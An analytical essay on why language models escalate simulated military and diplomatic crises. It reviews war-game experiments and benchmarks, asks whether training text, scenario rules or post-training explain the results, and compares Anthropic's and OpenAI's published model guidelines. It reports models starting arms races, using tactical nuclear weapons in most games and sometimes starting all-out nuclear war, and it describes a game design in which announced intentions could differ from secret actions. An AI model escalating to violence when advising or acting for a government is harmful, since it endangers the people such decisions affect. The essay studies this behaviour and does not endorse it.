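Suppose 90 of 100 border disputes end quietly and historians write one page about each, while the other 10 lead to wars that get 100 pages each. War then fills 1,000 of the 1,090 pages, about 92%, although only 10% of the disputes led to it. A model trained on those pages might predict that a crisis will end in war, and act on that prediction when asked to play a government. In several experiments, models have escalated simulated crises, and one possible reason is that people write more about wars than about disputes that end quietly.

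*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest such experiments. In each simulation, copies of the same model played eight imaginary nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated to some degree, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

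*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer contests. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

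At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached or passed each threshold.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started its war deliberately. Eight of the options were concessions of various sizes, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

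*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with a different design. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put real countries into the leading role. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

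These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Payne counted games rather than individual choices. An average game had two players and nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include one. Long games also let each side react to the other's threats. Payne's 95% is still about twice 47%, so Payne's models were probably more willing to strike on a typical turn than those in the benchmark.

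A single answer is also a poor guide to a model's tendencies. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts.

### Does the literature of conflict explain it?

Payne mentions the training text as one explanation, since Cold War strategists wrote at length about tactical nuclear weapons as things a commander might use. The best evidence for some influence of this kind comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which asks a model to advise a country that can destroy an unarmed rival without risk of retaliation. In one version, the country is already certain to win, so a strike gains it nothing. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese.

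The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, though the prompt had not. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for instance in a prefix used for people, pianos and streetcars that survived the bomb. But none of the answers mentioned either city, and Touchent could not inspect the training text. Sonnet also never launched in this version when the prompt was in French, though France has no comparable memory of nuclear attack. Five of the nine models showed no effect of language. Perhaps post-training had taught Claude more restraint than the other models, and reasoning in another language made that restraint more likely to affect its choice.

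Jensen and colleagues found another possible effect of the training text. Seven of their eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. News reports about North Korea are full of nuclear threats, so the models may have learned to associate the country with them. But a weak, isolated state may also have more reason to make such threats, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models' choices reflect an inherited stereotype or a sensible judgement about North Korea's position.

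The rules of the simulations explain at least part of the escalation. Touchent's prompt describes a leadership that expects to win, and launching always wins. Payne's games always ended with a winner and a loser, and one set of instructions warned the player that its opportunity might not come again. In Fearon's model of war, both sides can gain from a settlement, but a concession does little for a player who cares only about winning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its training was the same in both cases, so the training text alone can't explain the difference, though the scenarios also differed in other ways. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that the scenario's framing also affected escalation in an imagined dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised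 American coercion, and emphasising law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

Post-training probably matters too. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines to training on human preferences, which rewards harmless answers. Even when it escalated, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) reports that models with broadly similar training text differ widely in how they answer questions about real conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini failed 40% of the paper's tests, while the later GPT-5.4-mini failed 6%. The paper concludes that explicit norms matter more than the amount of text about a conflict, although companies publish too little about their training for anyone to be sure.

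Payne also suggests that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But fear can't be necessary for restraint, because Claude became far less likely to launch when it reasoned in Japanese, and there is no reason to think that switching languages made it afraid.

The literature of conflict may contribute to escalation, but the evidence for the other explanations is at least as good. A direct test would train two models on texts that differed only in how much space they gave to peaceful settlements, give both the same post-training, and test them in the same simulated crises. Until someone does this, a model's tendency to launch missiles is poor evidence about its training texts, and even poorer evidence that the people who wrote them wanted war.

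### What developers tell their models to take from history

Companies shape a model's character beyond what it learns from its training text. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. The two documents give the human record different roles.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the accumulated record of human culture, history, philosophy and practice as a much better ethical resource than anything the company could write. It says that moral traditions are still growing and can recognise their own failings, and Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to stay close to what deep strands of those traditions would endorse rather than to an average of the record. The constitution also says that Claude should suspect its reasoning if it reaches a conclusion that seriously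 conflicts with values most people share. This approach combines the hope that people's values would improve on reflection with something like Burke's distrust of clever schemes.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. On disputed questions, the model should normally describe the main views fairly and say how much support each has. Much of what the model knows about acts such as genocide, torture and forced labour comes from history, but OpenAI itself set the rule against helping anyone with them.

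Both approaches depend on choices that the historical record doesn't determine. Defences of slavery also drew on long traditions in religion, law and philosophy, so Anthropic has to trust Claude to recognise which parts of a tradition are worth developing. Before a model can report how much support each view has, someone must decide whose support to count, and in a library of eighteenth-century books the planters' views would have more support than those of the people they enslaved. Russell would probably object that both companies are putting values into the machine. But if a company declined to choose, its model would still tend to answer in certain ways, depending largely on who had written the most.
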